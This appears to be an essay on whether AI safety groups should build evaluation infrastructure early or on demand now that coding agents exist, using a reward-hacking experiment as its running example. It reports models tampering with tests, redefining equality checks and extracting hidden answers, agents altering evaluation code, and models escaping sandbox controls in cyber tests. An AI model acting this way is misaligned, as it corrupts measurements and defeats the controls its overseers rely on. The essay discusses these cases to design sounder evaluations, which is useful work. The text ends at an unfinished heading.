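# AI coding agents and the timing of AI safety research infrastructure

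## What an experiment on a new model needs

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the work consists of experiments in which researchers give a model tasks, record what it does and score the record. Research infrastructure is everything such an experiment needs besides the idea: code, data, written procedures, earlier results, test environments and computing power. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. They now produce much of the code in hours or days, which raises the question of whether a research group should build a piece of infrastructure before the model it wants to test exists or on demand ("just in time"), once the model is available.

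### From finished model to release

A model goes through several steps between the end of training and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs only in sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it in their ordinary work. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reported that the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack channels, its source code and its internal systems. Both the model and its safeguards go through a safety review before each new stage.

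Internal use turns up problems that tests miss. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, and they saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, wrote new tests for that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. The new tests were based on the model's own failures, so nobody could have written them in that form beforehand.

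Outside groups usually get access to a new model shortly before release. The test window, meaning the time researchers have to study the model before the decision their results should inform, is short. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do unaided, had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks on it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected other cases from published documents, using an AI model for the search and spot-checking its output. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and seven days with GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The list leaves out every model whose developer disclosed no duration, so it is weak evidence about the average. Still, most of the windows on it are shorter than the 20 business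 days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as the minimum appropriate for most systemic risks.

A group that doesn't already have the right experiments may not have time to assess a new model before launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it wanted to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

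After the window, the developer decides what safeguards the model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded from additional tests that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards as a result. Test results can therefore change what a developer does if they arrive in time.

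At release, the developer normally publishes a system card, a long document of test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics including biological and chemical risk, hacking ability, harmful requests and the model's conduct as an agent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. Developers would then face more decisions, and more deadlines for evidence, during training.

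### Crunch time

Short windows matter most to people who expect a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. During this short period, they expect AI to speed up its own development and safety work to be most urgent.

The idea of preparing for crunch time took shape in 2021 in a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. The post started from a claim its author had sometimes heard, that most of the work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) will happen in the last few years before the deadline. If that is true, the main job beforehand is to equip the people who will be working then. Most of the proposals concerned the researchers themselves, who should have access to the leading labs' systems, learn the relevant fields early, practise picking up new tools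 quickly and even work out how much rest they need. The author also expected some of the work to get easier, because researchers in the final stretch would at last have powerful systems to experiment on. Readers suggested fire drills, in which a group pretends for a week that a lab has announced a breakthrough. One reader worried that without rules agreed beforehand, people would spend much of crunch time arguing about whether it had begun.

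By 2025 some researchers thought it plausible that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027, and they wrote plans for that case. The plans listed more concrete needs than the 2021 post had: large collections of tests for deceptive behaviour, monitors that read a model's reasoning and watch its actions, and good data to train and calibrate those monitors. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposed that developers audit a model many times during training with several largely independent methods. When a warning sign appears, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again, and they would keep watching after release. This approach relies on trial and error rather than on understanding alignment deeply before powerful systems arrive. It therefore depends heavily on the tests, and the essay acknowledges that each round of testing and retraining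 selects slightly for models that the tests miss.

It remains unclear how close crunch time is. Anthropic wrote in the September system card that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its research staff, and that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question with access to non-public information from the company. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

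### How often does the model cheat?

Suppose a safety group wants to know how often a new model cheats on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that grade it. These tasks usually come with tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check the output. Instead of writing code that works, the model can change the tests or find some other way to make them pass, which researchers call reward hacking.

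This has already spoiled an evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours with an enormous margin of error if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

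An experiment that measured the cheating itself would need several pieces of infrastructure.

An experiment on a new model starts with a task set, the collection of problems the model has to solve. If honest work is always the easiest way to solve them, the researchers may see no cheating and learn nothing about what the model does under pressure. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of cheating, uses problems from ImpossibleBench, a set of ordinary programming tasks altered so that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often do pass, by editing the tests, redefining the "equals" comparison so that wrong answers count as right, or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

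The harness is the code that feeds tasks to the model, runs its actions and records what it does. In the *Truthgate* set-up, the model gets instructions, a file for its solution and a file of tests. It can submit three times and sees the test results after each try. A faulty harness is arguably worse than none, because a model whose commands never ran looks just like one that could not do the task. Small choices in the harness also matter. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats.

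The experiment also needs a grader to decide whether a run succeeded and whether it did so by cheating. The usual grading method is unsuitable because a cheating agent controls the files being tested. SWE-bench, a popular set of real software problems, runs its tests on the files the agent leaves behind. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) instead gives each task two scorers. The agent can read the first, and in some settings edit it. The second runs in an isolated container and recomputes the score on data the agent cannot reach. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove cheating, because honest code can also fail hidden tests, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a check for edited test files and an AI judge that reads the solution. The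 judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added very little.

The experiment pipeline is the set of programs that load the tasks, run the harness, apply the grader and compute the rate. It takes a model and a question and produces a scored result.

An AI judge makes mistakes, and to measure its error rate the group needs human-labelled transcripts, which are records of runs that people have read and marked as honest or cheating. The group can then compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels. Gabor and colleagues checked their automatic methods against human review in this way. The error rate matters because a judge that wrongly flags 3 honest runs in 100 would report 3% cheating for a model that never cheats.

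The experiment also needs a validated baseline, which is a reference measurement from earlier models that researchers have checked for correctness and can compare with the new result. A cheating rate of 10% is an increase if the previous model cheated 2% of the time and a decrease if it cheated 30% of the time. Because METR had run other public models on the same harness, it could report that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than any of theirs. Baselines can also go out of date. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5's figure of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR has since added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones, so that figure is not comparable with Sol's 11 hours.

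The protocol sets out in writing, before the run, what the researchers will measure, how they will score it and what follows from each result. This keeps them from choosing a scoring rule after seeing which answer each rule gives. Even a simple rate of cheating can be calculated in more than one way. If a model makes 100 attempts, 40 pass the visible tests, and review confirms that 10 of those 40 cheated, the rate is 10% of attempts or 25% of passes. *Countdown-Code* argues for dividing by passes, since a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise get a perfect score of zero. On impossible tasks, however, every pass is a cheat, so any model that passes even once would score 100%, and the group has to divide by attempts instead. The METR case shows how much such choices can change the results. METR had a standard rule, which was to count cheating as failure, and it published the alternatives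 beside it.

An isolated test environment is a computer system that the model cannot get out of, with no route to the internet or to anyone else's machines. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got past the controls around them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barriers inside the environment also protect the measurement. In one of METR's tasks, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

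Finally, the group needs computing power and access to the model. With too little computing power, it can't do enough runs for a precise estimate. If a model cheats in 10 runs out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 4% to 16%. If it cheats in 100 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to roughly 8% to 12%. Running the new model and four earlier ones 1,000 times each takes 5,000 runs, some of them on tasks that would take a person hours. The kind of access matters as well. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning.

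### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside its own harness. It can work for hours, reading and editing a project's files, running the program, reading the error messages and trying again. In 2024 most programmers who used AI took suggestions for the next few lines or copied code out of a chat window. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all came out in 2025, and by that November Gabor and colleagues were testing the three as popular products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions a tester who used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, a job that Anthropic says would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Anthropic sells the model, so the example is probably flattering.

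Agents working on long tasks write more code than any developer can review, which leaves automated tests as the only check (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). *SpecBench* tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating system. Every leading agent passed nearly all the tests it could see but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. A safety group that uses a coding agent to build the cheating experiment would therefore be relying on the same kind of system that cheats in it.

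An agent can now write a first version of the harness very quickly. It is much less clear how an agent can help with transcripts that people have to read, measurements of older models, or a scoring rule that several organisations have to accept. Researchers therefore need to decide which of these pieces can wait until the model arrives.

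## The case for building early and the case for waiting

Much of the debate about what can wait has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most participants considered research projects as a whole. But a project consists of code, data and judgements about what to measure, and an argument that holds for the code may not hold for the data.

### The case for building early

One LessWrong user laid out the case for early work step by step and asked readers to object. In slightly condensed form, the argument runs:

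1. Today's experiments are weak proxies, because the models that matter, those that could cause a catastrophe if a developer deployed them carelessly, do not exist yet.
2. About 90% of the work that counts will happen between the day a lab finishes training the first such model and the day it lets its own staff use it.
3. Safety researchers' hours will be extremely scarce in that period. Each day of delay could cost the lab a billion dollars of revenue and some of its lead, and the lab may employ far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now.
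4. It is therefore worth spending months now to save days, or even hours, then.
5. So researchers should run today's weak experiments even though the results tell them little, because the practice will make the later work slightly faster.

This argument predates September 2026, when OpenAI judged that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model with dangerous hacking abilities may therefore already exist. The premise holds better for dangers that no current model poses.

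Some of the time saved would come from rough rankings of techniques. If technique A beat technique B on today's models, a team can try A first and ignore the exact numbers. Some would come from finding out who is good at which kind of work, and the rest from tools that researchers can use again when a dangerous model arrives. The author's examples were Inspect, a framework for running evaluations of language models, and TransformerLens, a library for examining what happens inside them.

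If a researcher spends three months, or about 60 working days, on a tool that saves three days in crunch time, the work is worthwhile only if a day then is worth more than 20 days now. One reader who broadly shared the author's view thought that a day spent on particularly good research now could be worth a full day in crunch time. The benefit of building early also depends on how long the tool would take to build later. If a coding agent could produce it in an afternoon during crunch time, the three months of work would save only that afternoon.

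The main objection in the thread was that weak experiments give people false confidence. Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would give a weak result little weight and lose only the time the experiment took. The objector expected real people to enter crunch time with confident wrong ideas, which could slow them down or make them miss a fatal problem. The author accepted that this was a real drawback and said it was part of the reason for writing the argument down. The author thought that people who know the field well rarely read too much into the numbers, but that junior researchers hear their warnings as ordinary modesty. The objector doubted that the experienced people did much better. If a proxy is weak enough, even the rough lesson that A beats B may not carry over.

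The author also described how to choose a better proxy. A researcher should start from a problem that is likely to come up in crunch time, reason about it to find the part that remains uncertain, and build an experiment on a current model that reproduces that part. The researcher should then draw a qualitative lesson from the experiment.

The worry about false confidence applies more to results than to tools. A harness built for today's model can also run the next one, whatever researchers think of today's results. Still, a tool's builders decide what it checks for. OpenAI's older tests, for instance, missed unwanted behaviour in its long-running model.

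Some work on existing models may carry over directly. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees that safety research today is worth much less than research on later models. But in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* (May 2025), he points out that the best models people can trust in a dangerous period might be about as capable as the ones they already have. A developer could use those trusted models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones, and what researchers had learned about the trusted models would still hold.

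Another reader of the LessWrong argument questioned whether there would be a clear crunch time. Developers might keep adding and swapping models and tools in a running system and notice only much later that it had become dangerous. In that case, nobody would know when to start the sprint. Preparation can still help, because most major releases come with a short test window, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for Apollo Research.

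### The case for waiting

Under some conditions, putting a project off costs nothing. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a simple test. Let T be the date on which some technology makes research much faster, D the time the project will take with that technology, and U the date on which somebody will use the results. The project can wait if

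T + D < U

because finishing it sooner would not bring its use forward. The author's example is an imaginary Project Uranus, which takes five years with current methods and asks how best to exploit the planet's natural resources. Nobody will reach those resources for a long time. If an AI that speeds up the study arrives fairly soon, researchers lose nothing by waiting for it.

For research infrastructure, the technology is the coding agent, which already exists, and U is the day in the test window by which a piece of infrastructure has to work. Suppose a group gets a model for ten working days and needs the last five to run the experiment and write it up. If an agent and a researcher can build the harness in two days, it can wait until the model arrives. If people need four weeks to label transcripts from earlier models, the group has to start the labelling three weeks before the new model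 arrives.

The test covers one piece of infrastructure at a time, but a group usually postpones several. Four pieces that each need two days of the same researcher's attention can all pass the test, but together they need eight days and the group has only five. A group therefore has to add up the time needed for everything it postpones, and researchers' limited time matters as much here as in the case for building early.

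As its proposer admits, the test relies on dates that nobody knows exactly, and the usefulness of a result often varies over time. A reader gave another reason to wait. If the research becomes much easier, somebody else will probably do it before anyone needs it, so doing it now achieves less than it seems.

*You should delay engineering heavy research*, published by the AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka in January 2025, advises against starting bigger projects without a clear reason for doing them now. Paleka compared research to space travel, where a probe that leaves for Alpha Centauri in 2025 will probably arrive after one that leaves in 2040 because propulsion will have improved. He suggested assuming, as a starting point, that total coding time halves every year. A project would then take a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so a researcher should be able to explain why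 it has to happen this year.

Paleka applied the rule to five papers he had worked on in 2024. One described a competition in which teams attacked and defended chatbots. Most of the work had gone into the platform, the models were soon out of date, and he thought the paper would be easier to write and more relevant in 2026. Another, a 56-page study of consistency in AI forecasts, had taken a lot of engineering and might have done better as a quick 15-page paper. He was happier with the timing of the other three. The first was about stealing part of a commercial model, a security flaw that needed prompt reporting. Other researchers soon built on the second, which was about how models refuse requests. The third was a survey of open problems.

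He concluded that half of the papers had come at the wrong time, although he gave only two of the five a clearly unfavourable verdict. This is one researcher judging his own work in hindsight, so it is weak evidence about the field. But much of the effort in both badly timed papers went into engineering, as one would expect from his argument.

Paleka would still do work early if it finds vulnerabilities, builds lasting skills, or removes an obstacle for other researchers. He also makes exceptions for work that shapes policy or introduces a new line of research, because ideas take time to spread. Much shared infrastructure removes obstacles for other researchers, so his advice leaves more room for early building than the title suggests. One reader liked the idea of saving effort for a final sprint but worried that a group could keep waiting for better tools and miss the best moment to start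 without noticing.

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued for starting theoretical work early, even when people have no hope of finishing it before powerful AI arrives. He argued that even a half-finished line of research is useful because people can direct future AI researchers to continue it. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The advice to delay engineering also came up in the comments on the post.

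A commenter agreed, but thought the plan changed what researchers should do now. AI agents will pursue a line of research only if the people in charge of them choose it, so researchers should work on their credibility. They should also prepare to supervise agents, and delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other kinds of work. The commenter noted that these aims can conflict, because engineering-heavy results may be especially good at convincing outsiders. For example, a small safety group that delays building its test suite may also delay the evidence that would persuade a developer to give it access.

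Other researchers, writing in 2025 about how to automate safety experiments, suggested that if a project needs six months to a year of heavy engineering, a team might write the proposal, set it aside and work on something else. In their example, the team finishes ten small projects in six months, then the big project in another two. Doing only the big project would take seven months, so the team completes ten more projects with one extra month of work.

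The example assumes that the big project shrinks from seven months of work to two while the team does the small ones, a very steep drop of about 70% in half a year. At Paleka's rate of 50% a year, the big project would still take about five months, and the team would finish it in month eleven instead of month seven. That delay is harmless only if nobody needs the result sooner. The schedule also depends on AI speeding up engineering more than other work. If AI sped up every kind of work equally, the order of the projects would not affect when the team finished the whole list.

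The researchers who proposed the schedule made an exception for big projects that would substantially advance later ones. Their example was ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's software for experiments on keeping untrusted AI systems under control.

### Replies to the case for waiting

Easier engineering does not automatically produce finished research, and Greenblatt has roughly estimated how much of the benefit safety researchers might lose. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a "3x AI" as one that helps an AI company as much as having its employees work three times faster than they could with the AI of January 2023. A "10x AI" is equivalent to a tenfold speed-up. Elsewhere, Greenblatt has guessed, quite optimistically, that there might be one year with 3x AIs and one with 10x AIs. Safety researchers might then lose half of the benefit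 to integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, which would leave them with about six extra years' worth of work.

The two years are worth 13 ordinary years, 11 of them extra. Half of those 11 is five and a half years, so the loss is about as large as the gain. If better preparation cut the loss from a half to two-fifths, researchers would gain more than a year's worth of work. Greenblatt did not say how much of the loss comes from integration, so it is unclear from his guess how much a group would recover by building early.

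Greenblatt's definition suggests why integration could matter so much. The multipliers describe what an AI achieves after people have had a reasonable time to fit it into their work, and he suggests six months. If a much stronger generation arrived every year, people would spend half of each year adjusting.

Another researcher, who wants to automate safety research outside the big labs, was more pessimistic. This researcher thinks the bottleneck is the infrastructure needed to use current models, which could take more than two years to set up. A group that already had it could connect each new model as it came out, and would improve its research more than the model alone would allow. Coding agents can now write much of the code, so two years is probably too long for that part. The estimate may be closer to right for raising money, obtaining computing power and learning which jobs an agent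 can do without supervision.

Some tools save more time than they took to build so quickly that it hardly matters whether they last. The researchers who proposed the schedule also listed several such tools, each of which would take between a week and three months to build. They had found that coding agents made small mistakes with widely used programming libraries, but misunderstood the basic structure of niche ones for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their remedies included a guide that an agent writes from its own mistakes for later agents to read, and a ready-made sandbox for experiments in which the agent may change only certain files. Without such limits, agents sometimes altered the evaluation code while fixing an error, which could make the scores too high or too low.

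The researchers thought a day spent on a good sandbox could easily be worthwhile, because agents could then try any number of variants in it. A guide to the mistakes of a 2025 model has probably lost most of its value by now, but it only had to save a few days of confusion to be worth writing. They therefore recommended postponing big engineering projects and building tools for agents straight away. The two recommendations are consistent because the tools save time immediately, while the big projects take less work every month.

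Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave a more general rule in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and a podcast. She expects AI to do a large share of the protective work in crunch time, so she advises people preparing for that period to ask what AI will be worst at then and, in many cases, to specialise in that now.

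Cotra expects AI to be much better at work where people can recognise success quickly. Programming is the obvious example, because a developer can train a model on whether its code ran. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, easy checking helps companies improve their models at a task and lets an agent keep finding and fixing its own mistakes while it works. Easy-to-verify tasks, whose results a program can check with little effort, are therefore good candidates for building on demand.

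Cotra would also start early on anything with a long lead time, meaning the calendar time between starting something and being able to rely on it. Her examples include stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, as well as social consensus. She thinks an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down needs years before people naturally turn to it. More intelligence would not shorten those years by much. A reader of Nesov's post made a similar point about research on ageing. Most of that research is collecting data on very slow processes, so the more data people gather before capable AI arrives, the easier it will be for the AI to continue the work.

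Organisations also have lead times. Cotra explained that at Open Philanthropy a junior staff member usually proposes a grant, which then goes through two to four layers of approval. Spending a billion dollars on work that had suddenly become easy to automate would need a different process, and she did not know what it would look like.

By this standard, the size of a piece is a poor guide to when a group should start it. In the cheating experiment, the harness may be thousands of lines long, but a researcher can check within minutes whether it runs. The rule for scoring a cheating attempt may fit on half a page, but several organisations may need months to agree on it.

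### Where the two sides disagree

Few people fully hold either view. Both sides expect engineering to become cheaper, treat researchers' time as the scarce resource, and think some work should start now. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) combines the two positions. In March, Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical alignment work within six to twelve months, including running a standard set of tests on a new model, and he advised against hiring people mainly for such work. He expected AI to help much less with turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps doubling the speed, with no sudden change within 18 months. He still concluded that researchers should build infrastructure now, so that a few people with good judgement could direct a large amount of automated work.

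The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts, such as whether infrastructure built today will still be useful when the model arrives. The LessWrong user who argued for building early expected general tools such as Inspect to last. Results from a tool can become outdated much faster, as Paleka found with his competition and METR found with its older time horizons.

People also disagree about how much warning there will be. Cotra said her plan needs a period when AI is already very useful for safety work but not yet uncontrollable. People would have to see that period coming, and it would have to last at least six months or a year. A group with six months could write most of its code after the period began and recover from a failed first attempt, but a group that gets a model for ten days has much less room for mistakes.

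Anyone who plans to build on demand also needs access to a good coding agent when the time comes. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that no lab has much of a lead, so at least one will keep selling models close to the best. Others replied that the labs might stop selling their strongest models or keep most of the computing power for themselves. Cotra guessed that the leading companies would be within about a month of one another when crunch time began, and that outsiders who could afford AI labour would probably be able to buy it. She was very uncertain about what would happen after that.

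The case for waiting depends most on how fast the cost of engineering is falling, and estimates differ widely. Paleka assumed that the cost of coding falls 50% a year, while the ten-project schedule implies a fall of about 70% in six months. Greenblatt expected safety work to be harder to speed up than other work. At the time of her interview, the best experiment Cotra knew of was a randomised trial by METR, in which software developers with access to AI took longer over their tasks than those without it, but she did not expect that result to last.

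## How much faster coding agents make research

How long a group can wait depends on how much time coding agents save. Published estimates range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Some of that spread comes from better models, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things: the time one task takes, the value of a person's work, or the progress of a whole company.

### Timing people at work

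The slowdown comes from METR's first trial, which covered February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools in that trial are out of date, but the gap of roughly 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speedup.

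In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, and the new ones took 4% less. The interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero.

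The true saving is probably larger, because developers who disliked working without AI held back some of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Others had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did unrelated work while an agent was running. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup and listed other designs that might work better.

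One of those designs gives everybody the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model to some purpose. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

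That figure compares two AI models, so it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already saved over working by hand. The models are less than a year apart, which roughly fits Paleka's assumption that coding time halves every year. But this was only one task, and it suits an agent well because the agent can measure the script's running time after every change.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026 about how AI affected their work. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of what they produced, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times.

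A large speedup can add little value when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week getting an agent to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9, but the academic has gained only a small website.

The respondents estimated that the value gain was a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. They are not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR looked closely at the seven who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who presumably knew the result of the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other subgroup.

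In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR looked at how fast the company's models improve, which depends on everything its researchers do. The assessment took eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

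The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

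The estimate drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In either case, benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, which many research tasks lack.

### Work that an agent can check for itself

Agents do far better when they can check their own results. In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes giving agents two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour. He spent an hour or two on instructions, much of which he could reuse, and occasionally nudged the agents. He judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The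 code quality was low.

An agent on such a project can write a set of tests for the finished program and then keep revising its code against them for as long as somebody pays for the computing. It can also improve the tests along the way, and several AIs can write separate sets so that one bad test does less damage.

Greenblatt got much less from work that does not allow this kind of loop. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised a lot, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and they wasted time waiting for runs. On small safety research projects, they managed pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was their judgement, because they made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it was not. Greenblatt often compensated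 by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which meant a lot of low-value work.

He estimated in March that, on easy-to-verify tasks needing few new ideas, agents would succeed half the time on work that takes a person between a month and several years. He expected them to succeed nine times out of ten only on much shorter tasks, ones that take a person hours or days, even at the end of 2026. A group that has one chance to test a new model needs reliability closer to nine in ten.

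These are one person's estimates of how long people would have taken, and Greenblatt did not say what the projects were, so outsiders cannot check them. The general pattern seems plausible, though, because it follows from how developers train models and how agents work. Greenblatt distinguished three levels:

1. An agent can check its own result quickly and cheaply.
2. The developer can check results during training, but the agent cannot easily do so while it works.
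3. Nobody can check the result easily.

He thought performance dropped much more from the first level to the second than from the second to the third. So the useful question for a research group is whether the agent itself will be able to tell that a piece of infrastructure works.

Agents have become stronger since April, but their judgement still seems to lag. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), also from Epoch, concluded from early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

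Even in programming, code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for a version of SWE-bench. A throwaway harness does not need to meet a maintainer's standards of style, but one that other groups will extend probably does.

An agent can check some parts of the cheating experiment much more easily than others. Some checks use known-answer cases, which are test items whose correct result the researchers already know.

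| Piece | What would show that it works | Can an agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | An older model's commands run, and the log records them | Yes, in minutes |
| Experiment pipeline | Known-answer cases come out right | Yes, once the cases exist |
| Grader with hidden tests | Honest solutions pass and planted cheats fail | Yes, for the kinds of cheating that somebody thought to plant |
| Task set | No honest solution passes, and the tasks tempt models to cheat | The first point often, the second only by running models |
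| Isolated test environment | Every attempt to get out fails | Partly, since an untried way out may remain |
| AI judge | Its verdicts match those of human readers | Only with human-labelled transcripts |
| Validated baseline | Repeated runs on earlier models agree | Yes, but each check uses a lot of computing power |
| Human-labelled transcripts | Several careful readers agree | No, because the labels are the standard |
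| Protocol | Other organisations accept it | No |

Computing power and access to the model are missing from the table because an agent does not make them.

The pieces also depend on one another. If the labelling takes four weeks, the AI judge effectively takes four weeks too, even if an agent writes it in an afternoon. Similarly, if a pipeline's known-answer cases are transcripts, it isn't ready until people have read them.

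### A 20-day experiment

Suppose the cheating experiment takes a researcher 20 working days, with ten spent coding and ten spent reading transcripts, deciding on the scoring, waiting for runs and writing up. An agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts the coding to one day and leaves the other ten days unchanged, so the experiment takes 11 days, which is about 1.8 times faster overall.

In general, if coding took a share a of the time and becomes s times faster, then

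new time = old time × (1 − a + a/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. With a = 0.5 and s = 10, the bracket comes to 0.55. With s = 100, the experiment still takes 10.1 days, and faster coding can't bring it below ten days.

An 11-day experiment would not fit into the ten business days that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Before coding agents, writing the code in advance could have saved a group ten days in the window, but now it would save only one. Doing four days of the other work beforehand, such as settling the scoring and labelling older transcripts, would save four days and let the group finish in seven. Coding agents have made it much less urgent to write code early, but not to do the rest of the preparation early.

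The example leaves out the time someone spends checking the agent's code. If that takes two days, the total rises from 11 to 13. It also leaves out agents' help with work other than coding. If the other ten days shrank by a factor of just 1.3, they would take 7.7 days and the experiment would take 8.7. That would save 2.3 days, while further improvements in coding speed could save at most one.

### Kwa's model

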